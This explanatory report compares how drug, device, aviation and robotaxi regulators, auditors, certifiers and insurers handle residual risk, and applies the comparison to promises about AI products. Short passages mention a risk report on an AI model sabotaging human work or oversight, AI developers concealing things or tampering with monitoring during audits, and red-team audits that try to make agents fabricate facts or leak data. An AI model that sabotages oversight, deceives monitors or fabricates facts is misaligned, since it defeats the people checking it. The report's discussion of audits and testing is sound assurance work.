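An AI vendor can adopt the severity classes without knowing any failure rate. In the job-matching feature, an awkward sentence might count as minor, and a false statement that a candidate lacks a required licence as major. The vendor could use more of its tests to look for such false statements and set a stricter limit on them. As the 737 MAX showed, someone outside the development team should check the classes and the assumptions behind them.

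The ALARP approach also carries over fairly well. A customer can ask which extra safeguards the vendor considered, what they would have cost, and why it left them out. The vendor can answer without a precise failure rate, but it does need a rough estimate of the harm each safeguard would prevent.

The very low failure probabilities used in these industries are harder to apply to language models. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of records for similar pumps and sensors, and physics limits how a pump can behave. Nobody has such records for a language model released last month, and its failures may depend on the wording of a request. Unlike the wear that makes a valve stick, an attacker can also deliberately cause a failure at the worst moment.

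DO-178C is hard to apply to a language model because developers can't trace a requirement such as "do not invent qualifications" to particular parameters among billions. They can still use the standard's methods on the ordinary software around the model, including the code that checks permissions. Regulators' confidence in DO-178C comes from a long service record, and a new development process for AI models would need to build its own record.

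The calculations and the service records also depend on designs that change slowly. The FAA expects a manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft to assess how the change affects the original safety analysis. Such an assessment is much harder for a model that changes every month.

Independent layers can help AI products, provided the vendor measures how often they fail together. Suppose a model makes a harmful error once in 1,000 answers, and a second model that checks the answers misses one error in 50 on a standard test. If those failures were independent, about one answer in 50,000 would be harmful. But if both models were trained on similar text, the checker may share the first model's mistakes. The vendor can test for this by giving the checker 200 of the first model's actual errors. If it misses 80 of them, the product will give a harmful answer about once in 2,500 uses, twenty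 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

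## How do medicine and automated driving handle harms that appear after release?

Nobody can calculate from a drug's chemical structure how many patients it will harm, whereas refinery engineers can work from the failure rates of valves and sensors. Regulators still approve drugs after trials too small to reveal rare side effects, and they expect to learn about those effects once patients take the drug. Automated cars reach the road in much the same way, although their regulators have far less experience.

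### What approval of a medicine means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if well-controlled trials show that it works and if its benefits outweigh its known risks for a stated use. Some chemotherapy drugs occasionally cause fatal infections. The FDA can approve such a drug for leukaemia, which would otherwise kill most patients, but it would reject a hay fever tablet with the same side effect. So approval does not mean that a drug is harmless. Approval also depends on the label, which sets out the dose, the patients who should take the drug and the warnings.

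Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials, and it causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 has liver failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one in 10,000 patients. Trials will probably miss this side effect, and if a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company would need to test the drug on about 30,000 patients, but trials often have fewer than 3,000. An international guideline from 1994 suggests about 1,500 people for a long-term medicine against a condition that isn't life-threatening, with only 100 of them treated for a full year. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000.

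Harm is even harder to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. If a patient in a trial has liver failure, doctors will suspect the drug, but older people have heart attacks anyway. Suppose 1,500 patients take the drug and 1,500 take a placebo, and the drug raises the risk of a heart attack during the trial from 1% to 1.5%. About 22 patients on the drug and 15 on the placebo would be expected to have heart attacks, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial of this size has only about one chance in four of finding a statistically significant difference, although the drug would cause 5,000 heart attacks in a million patients.

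### Reports, studies and warnings

After approval, American doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and the manufacturer must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. However, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The reports also omit people who took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

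Analysts look for unusual proportions instead. If 4% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about all other drugs, they have reason to investigate. They can compare the medical records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who didn't, or the FDA can require the company to run another trial. Depending on the result, the FDA may add a warning to the label, restrict who can take the drug, or seek its withdrawal.

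These corrections are routine. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had needed a new boxed warning, a safety announcement about a serious risk, or withdrawal. The first such action typically came about four years after approval. Only three of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how long it can take to detect a drug's harms after release. It was designed to relieve arthritis with less stomach damage than older painkillers cause. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, about 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which had shown no sign of additional heart attacks or strokes. According to the original label, only about 800 arthritis patients had taken it for a year or longer. At the rates a later trial found, 800 patients taking Vioxx for a year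 would have had about 12 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, compared with about six without the drug.

In 2000 Merck published VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach complications, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published paper counted only 17 of the 20, and the journal's editors later criticised the omission. Merck suggested that naproxen protects the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the difference, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

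A trial testing whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had such an event, or 1.50 per 100 patients a year, compared with 26 on the placebo, or 0.78 per 100. The risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

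The increase amounts to one additional event a year for every 140 patients, so the side effect was not rare. It went unnoticed for so long because heart attacks are common among people who take arthritis drugs. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from relative risks in other studies, so the estimate is rough, but even a tenth as many cases would be a disaster.

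In February 2005, a committee of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, presumably with strong warnings, because some patients can't tolerate any other painkiller. Merck never brought it back. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system that searches millions of patients' health records for harms from approved drugs.

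### Medical devices and the risk left over

Medical device makers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. For software that examines brain scans and alerts a specialist to suspected strokes, the manufacturer lists hazards, such as a missed stroke or a false alarm, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each. It then reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference, starting with a safer design, then protective measures such as an automatic check that the scan is readable, and finally warnings and training. An AI vendor's notice that "this assistant can make mistakes" would fall in the last category.

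The manufacturer then compares each hazard's residual risk with limits it set in advance, since the standard contains no numerical limits. If a risk is still too high and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefit outweighs it.

The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together, because risks that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable in combination. Each false alarm from the stroke software takes a specialist only a minute, but a specialist who gets thirty a day may start to ignore the alerts and miss real strokes. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must disclose the significant residual risks to users in the documents that come with the device. After release, it must collect information from users and reopen the analysis if a new hazard appears or an earlier risk estimate proves too low.

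American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Under FDA rules, a device meets the safety requirement if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate warnings. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Hospitals therefore can't assume that an "FDA-cleared" device went through a large clinical trial.

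### Devices that change after approval

A medical device that improves with new data would normally need a new review for every significant change. Since a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and the risks they could create. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

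The manufacturer of the stroke software might plan to retrain it on scans from new types of scanner. The plan could require each new version to be tested on 300 scans of confirmed strokes that the developers had never used, with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of strokes. A version that catches 280 would pass, but one that catches 275 (about 92%) would fail, because a version whose true detection rate is below 90% could easily score that well by luck. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms and a way to restore the old version. The manufacturer could not use the plan to turn the product into a tumour detector, because that is a different intended use.

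Such a plan addresses the kind of change that went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025, because the vendor has to decide, before seeing the test scores, what would block an update. But a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, so the list of tests is harder to keep short.

### Where an automated car may drive

Developers of automated cars also state where and when their system is meant to work, for example on city streets below a certain speed and without snow. They call these conditions the operational design domain. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the domain lists the conditions but not how often each occurs. Developers prefer to test chosen dangerous scenarios, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, because driving enough ordinary miles costs too much. Zhao and colleagues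 note that even if a developer tests every scenario on its list, the probability of a crash per mile remains unknown. To estimate it, the developer would also need to know how common the scenarios are and how closely the simulator resembles the road.

The car industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under its standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances according to society's moral concepts, so the developer has to choose and defend the actual criteria. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, the developer makes that defence in a safety case. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

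UL 4600 also requires the developer to choose measurements that would show, after release, if part of the safety case is wrong. A developer that claims its car recognises closed lanes might count how often the car enters one. Each entry is evidence against the claim, even if nobody is hurt.

The main goal of the safety case for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo has expanded in steps, opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that each expansion includes trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads.

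### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The comparison is with the average human driver of a passenger vehicle in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault. The counts in the table are calculated from the published differences and percentages. The intervals are approximate, based on those counts, and treat the human rate as exact.

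| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

Waymo employees produced these figures, but their method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The largest improvement over human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer that injured someone (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

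The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction when it examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests because the researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

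The human benchmark involves some judgement too. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The data cover many versions of the software and include little or no driving in snow. Although the fleet has driven almost the distance that RAND's calculation called for, Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

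Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, because any bias these objections identify would have to be very large to cancel a reduction of this size. No comparable evidence exists for its competitors. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 preprint, compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show how often any operator's cars crash.

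### Recalls and the freeway ban

A vendor that promised "zero incidents" based on this record would have broken its promise 183 times, counting only crashes with injuries. The total will probably rise as the fleet grows, even if the cars improve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

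Waymo has also recalled its cars repeatedly. In each recall, it formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a safety defect, which it usually fixes with a software update.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes into obstacles in the road |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water on faster roads |
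| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Entering closed ramps and construction zones |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes; disobeying police hand signals |

The first and third rows come from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), and the second and fourth from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The last row, which covers the whole fleet, comes from Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

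Two of the repairs, for school buses and construction zones, may not have worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the school bus update failed, and that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars entered construction sites, and resumed in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

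On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, and pointed out that the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries.

The ban and the crash figures are compatible. Waymo has too few freeway miles to include in its comparison with human drivers, so the comparison covers only surface streets and provides no evidence about the conditions in which the cars failed. Crash counts also leave out cars that drive past construction workers without hitting anyone. The regulator had to treat these near misses as evidence in their own right, much as developers should under UL 4600.

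### What the maker owes after release

At release, a drug company promises that the benefits outweigh the known risks for the patients described on the label. A device maker promises much the same for the device's intended use, and a robotaxi company claims that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk within their operating conditions. Each also takes on duties that a typical chatbot vendor does not have. Device makers in the United States generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, and robotaxi operators have five days to report a serious crash. All three also answer to authorities that can take a drug or device off the market or robotaxis off the freeway.

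How quickly that authority acts depends heavily on the kind of harm. California banned Waymo from its freeways five days after the second incident, because anyone who watched the video could see the car was doing something wrong. Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four years after VIGOR, because no doctor could tell a heart attack caused by the drug from one that would have happened anyway. Much of the harm from a chatbot's bad advice is probably also hard to trace to its cause, so the vendor will find it only by looking for it.

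## What do audits, certificates, warranties and insurance promise about an AI system?

Few AI vendors answer to a regulator like the FDA, so a cautious buyer looks for someone else to vouch for the product. An auditor may give an opinion, a certifier may issue a certificate, and an insurer may agree to pay for certain failures. All of them expect some failures, and their documents state fairly precisely what they promise.

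### The form of an auditor's opinion

Auditors have standard wording for opinions on matters other than financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law. Many follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, including by testing the company's controls and seeking evidence from outside. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, which may mostly involve questioning staff and looking for odd trends, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

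Neither opinion is a guarantee. Auditors check samples and use judgment, and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB therefore describes reasonable assurance as less than absolute, and considers reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to zero very rarely possible or worth the cost.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all vendors' reports on their own tests would be materially wrong if nobody checked them. If the vendors' internal checks catch 60% of the wrong reports and an auditor catches 90% of those that remain, 2% of all reports are wrong and still receive a clean opinion. If the auditor does less work and catches only half of those that remain, the figure is 10%. Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance is a matter of professional judgment that auditors ordinarily cannot express as a number, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean 95% confidence.

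An auditor's opinion also covers only a particular statement, which may claim little. For example, a vendor might state that its chatbot failed three times in 3,000 test conversations in March. An auditor can check the records and correctly confirm this, but the chatbot may still fail about 1,000 times in its next million conversations.

An opinion on a process, such as the vendor's procedure for approving updates, normally covers only the period the auditor examined, and the auditor gives no conclusion about whether the process will keep working. Auditors do give opinions on forecasts, but in the template wording they state that the forecast is "properly prepared" according to stated criteria. An auditor could in principle say this about a forecast of a chatbot's failures without vouching that it will come true.

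ISAE 3000 also prohibits auditors from reporting a conclusion by a symbol alone and requires them to make a written report readily available with it. A buyer who sees an "independently assured" logo on a vendor's website can reasonably ask for that report, and should worry if there isn't one.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

ISAE 3000 gives auditors wording for their conclusions but doesn't specify what to examine at an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor may see and for how long.

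| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, queried from outside; a few private documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment |
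| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; internal safety documents; staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal communications about safety | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
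| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions on training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows about |

As of January 2026, auditors had tried only the first level. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to become practical by mid-2026 and the two highest in 2027 at the earliest, if somebody invests heavily in the necessary tools. They estimate, very roughly, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the others several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second for the leading ones.

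At the first level, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says about itself, and the work would not meet some other professions' standards for an audit. At the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, which removes the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat.

A higher level gives more certainty that the auditor's conclusion is true, but not necessarily that the model is safe. For example, an auditor at the fourth level could establish almost beyond doubt that a system fails once in 1,000 uses. The example conclusions all describe what the company did or which capabilities its model demonstrated, and none gives a number of future incidents. Even for the fourth level, Brundage and colleagues state that no verification regime provides absolute guarantees.

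They also want audit findings to expire. Because developers keep changing their systems, a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would be much better than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, though someone would have to keep checking the assumptions.

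Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate models, set standards or insure AI products, and these would gain business if audits became normal. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's claims of how badly the world needs audits. It is less of a concern for the descriptions of what each level can miss, because those run against the authors' interest.

Developers use similarly guarded language in their own assessments. In 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage human work or oversight, along with the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk as very low but not negligible. This wording is honest because it allows that sabotage could happen. But "very low" is not a number, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic means one chance in a thousand or one in a million,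 and that difference matters a great deal for a catastrophe.

### What the EU requires

European law also accepts some residual risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". Like the very similar approach that medical device makers follow, the Act sets no numerical limit. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose beforehand, which implies that the law allows for some failures.

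These duties apply to employment systems from December 2027, and for most of those systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. So if SEEK offered its job-matching feature in Europe and the feature counted as high-risk, the CE mark would normally mean that SEEK, not an independent assessor, had judged the residual risk acceptable. Authorities can later disagree and demand corrections.

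### What an auditor attests in Illinois

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, it requires every frontier-model developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it was then the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. Members of Congress had released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license organisations to audit these developers, and Virginia had ordered a study of the idea.

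The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and sign to certify the results. "Substantially" leaves room for small breaches, as "in all material respects" does in an ordinary audit opinion.

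The audit is also narrow in scope. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without human supervision. A model that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice falls outside this definition. The developer also writes the framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the company chooses the thresholds. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it and receive a clean report.

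The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer is not allowed to make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is a little harsh, because a few organisations already carry out first-level assessments and the requirement does not start until 2028. But the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for AI safety. ISAE 3000 could supply the form of the opinion, though somebody would still have to write the criteria.

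### Does a certificate protect the developer in court?

A clean audit in Illinois gives the developer no immunity. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An injured person can't sue under it, and New York's law on frontier models likewise bars such suits, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. But the Illinois Act leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, so that person can still bring an ordinary claim, such as one for negligence. Both sides could presumably use the published audit report as evidence.

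The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that announces "our model poses no catastrophic risk" would therefore need reasonable grounds for ruling out the risk entirely.

California considered giving certificates legal force. Under an early version of its bill SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or property damage from a certified AI system would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the legislature's summaries of later versions, which no longer mention the presumption. The summary of the version that became law in September 2026 doesn't mention it either.

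The change matters if a certifier approves a system after a weak test and the system then injures somebody. Under the early version, that approval would have made it harder for the victim to win a lawsuit. Under the enacted version, the certificate is at most one piece of evidence about the developer's care.

The remaining provisions require a California agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how it will select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency. Buyers will thus be able to find out from the state which assessors meet its standards, but developers can choose not to hire one.

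### What a performance warranty pays for

A performance warranty is a contract term that requires the vendor to pay or make repairs if a measured result falls below a threshold.

Suppose a vendor sells a contract-review tool for €200,000 a year and warrants that it will find at least 95% of termination clauses. Each quarter, an outside lawyer tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen clauses. For every full percentage point below 95%, the vendor pays the customer €20,000, up to a cap of €100,000 a year. The warranty excludes scanned documents and contracts in languages other than English. In the second quarter, the tool finds 927 of the 1,000 clauses, or 92.7%. This is 2.3 points short, so the vendor pays €40,000 for the two full points.

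Suppose that in the third quarter the tool finds 96% of the clauses but misses one that costs the customer €600,000. The vendor owes nothing under the warranty, because the tool exceeded the threshold. A missed clause in a German contract would not count in the calculation at all. This warranty is the wrong protection for a customer whose main worry is one disastrous error, even if the vendor pays reliably.

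Chance affects the payments too. If the tool's true accuracy is exactly 95%, random variation in the sample will still trigger a payment in about 9% of quarters. If its true accuracy is 94%, the vendor will owe nothing in nearly half of quarters. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error, but the lawyer has to check every clause in it.

The Armilla Guaranteed warranty, described earlier, has the same basic structure. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, it is backed by insurers and reinsurers including Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* contrasts this backing with an ordinary contract, which contains a promise but sets aside no money to fulfil it. In one of its examples, the vendor of a chatbot for law firms and financial institutions used the warranty to guarantee accurate outputs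 and "minimal hallucinations". Promising minimal hallucinations is more defensible than promising none, but a buyer can't know what level is guaranteed unless the contract specifies a number.

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018. It either backs a vendor's warranty or insures a company against errors in the AI it uses. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes Barker, a firm that uses AI to value luxury goods that serve as collateral for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference, and Munich Re covers Barker's liability. If Barker valued a watch at $50,000 and the lender could sell it for only $42,000, Barker would owe $8,000. A warranty works well in such a case because the error and the loss are the same sum of money, which anybody can check, whereas an error in medical advice has no such dollar value.

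Munich Re recommends this kind of cover for errors that are frequent and individually small but add up to a large loss. It also tells prospective customers that "the risk of underperformance cannot be fully avoided by technical means". Munich Re has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the claim is consistent with the statistics of testing.

Neither company advertises typical thresholds, caps or exclusions, so a buyer has to find them in the contract. The main practical advantage of a warranty over older insurance is speed. Weldon (2025) explains in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* that a customer whose vendor has only conventional errors-and-omissions insurance typically has to sue the vendor to get paid. Under a warranty, missing the threshold triggers the payment. One executive Weldon quotes thinks the idea is still at an early stage, especially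 in healthcare, where it is often unclear whether the software vendor, the hospital or the doctor is responsible for an error.

### Does a warranty show that the product is good?

A warranty can signal quality if a bad vendor cannot afford to offer it, but a cap on payouts may make it affordable for good and bad vendors alike. Take again the two vendors who promise $500 for each failure, one whose system fails once in 10,000 uses and one whose system fails once in 100. A customer who uses either system 100,000 times a year will see about ten failures from the first or 1,000 from the second. Without a cap, the promise costs the first vendor about $5,000 a year and the second about $500,000. With a cap of $2,000 a year, it costs each of them $2,000, so a buyer who sees only the warranty cannot tell which system is better.

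Exclusions have a similar effect, and so do conditions that customers are likely to break. For example, if the warranty applies only when a person has reviewed every output, a vendor with a poor product can expect most customers to have skipped some reviews.

Cybersecurity companies offered such warranties some years before AI vendors did. In 2016 SentinelOne, which sells software that blocks malware, promised customers up to $1,000 for each computer that ransomware locked, with a limit of $1 million per company. A firm with 5,000 locked computers would receive at most $200 for each, which may be a small part of its losses.

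Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore examined cyber warranties in a 2020 article, *Cyber Warranties: Market Fix or Marketing Trick?*. In principle, a warranty can help buyers identify which security products work and give the vendor a reason to improve them. Whether it does depends on the terms, and Woods and Moore drew attention to the exclusions and to the duties customers must fulfil before the vendor will pay. A large advertised payout may attract buyers even if hardly anyone could ever collect it.

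The same doubt applies to AI warranties, because there is better evidence that they help vendors sell than that they identify good products. The technology chief of SkyHive credits the certification and warranty from Armilla with making the company more attractive to customers. Testimonials like this don't include data on warranty claims. To judge the warranties, a buyer would want to know how many vendors have missed their thresholds, how many customers asked for payment and how many received it.

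A warranty is somewhat more informative when an insurer backs it. Armilla assesses a product before covering it, and a careful insurer will refuse a vendor that is likely to miss its threshold, or charge it more. The premium therefore contains information that the warranty's existence alone does not. If an insurer charges €3,000 a year to cover payments of up to €100,000, it presumably expects to pay out less than €3,000 in an average year. Vendors seldom show customers the premium, but customers can ask for it.

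### A certificate that leads to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that opened to the public in July 2025, wants to link certificates directly to insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, combines existing frameworks, such as NIST's for AI risk management, with auditable safeguards specific to agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's plan, in which independent auditors try to make an agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. An insurance policy then covers the vendor and its customers if the agent causes harm, and the price depends on how safe the agent appears to be.

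The company's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this with car insurance. Drivers whose cars have airbags pay less, and he thinks an agent that passes the audit could likewise get better terms. Vendors would then have a financial reason to make their agents safer, even where no regulation requires it. Insurers have promoted safety before, by supporting the testing of electrical appliances and the crash-testing of cars.

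The comparison with car insurance is reasonable but optimistic. Car insurers set their prices from millions of past accidents, so they know roughly how much an airbag saves. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, which also change much faster than cars. Until enough claims come in, the discount for passing the audit will reflect the insurer's opinion of the audit more than any measured reduction in harm. The company also writes the standard, arranges the insurance and benefits if more vendors seek certification. It has more reason to keep the standard strict if it carries a large share of the losses than if other insurers carry them.

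Kvist also likens AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security standard that many American software companies use to reassure business customers. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion about a company's controls, and the more thorough type covers a stated period in the past. Companies with good SOC 2 reports still suffer data breaches, and few people in the industry take the report as a promise that they won't. An AIUC-1 certificate should likewise be read as showing only that an agent met the criteria when the auditors examined it. The insurance exists because the agent may still cause harm later.

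### Why some insurers exclude AI

Older business insurance policies often don't mention AI, though many companies assume their ordinary coverage includes it. When a policy covers AI by accident, insurers call this "silent" coverage. A dispute over a chatbot's bad advice could then depend on wording meant to cover employees' carelessness.

Some insurers have begun to remove the doubt about coverage by excluding AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities connected with AI. WR Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for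 generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests quickly, because the present uncertainty helps nobody.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, even if it fails no more often than people do, because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of an AI error that costs €100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so it can easily set a price. But if all 500 companies use the same model, one faulty update could harm them all. The average annual loss is still €1 million, but it may arrive as a single €50 million bill about once every fifty years, which a small insurer would not survive.

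Munich Re describes the same property when it calls AI errors systematic, meaning that a model keeps making a mistake until somebody finds and corrects it. A careless employee in one office, by contrast, does not cause the same mistake in 499 others.

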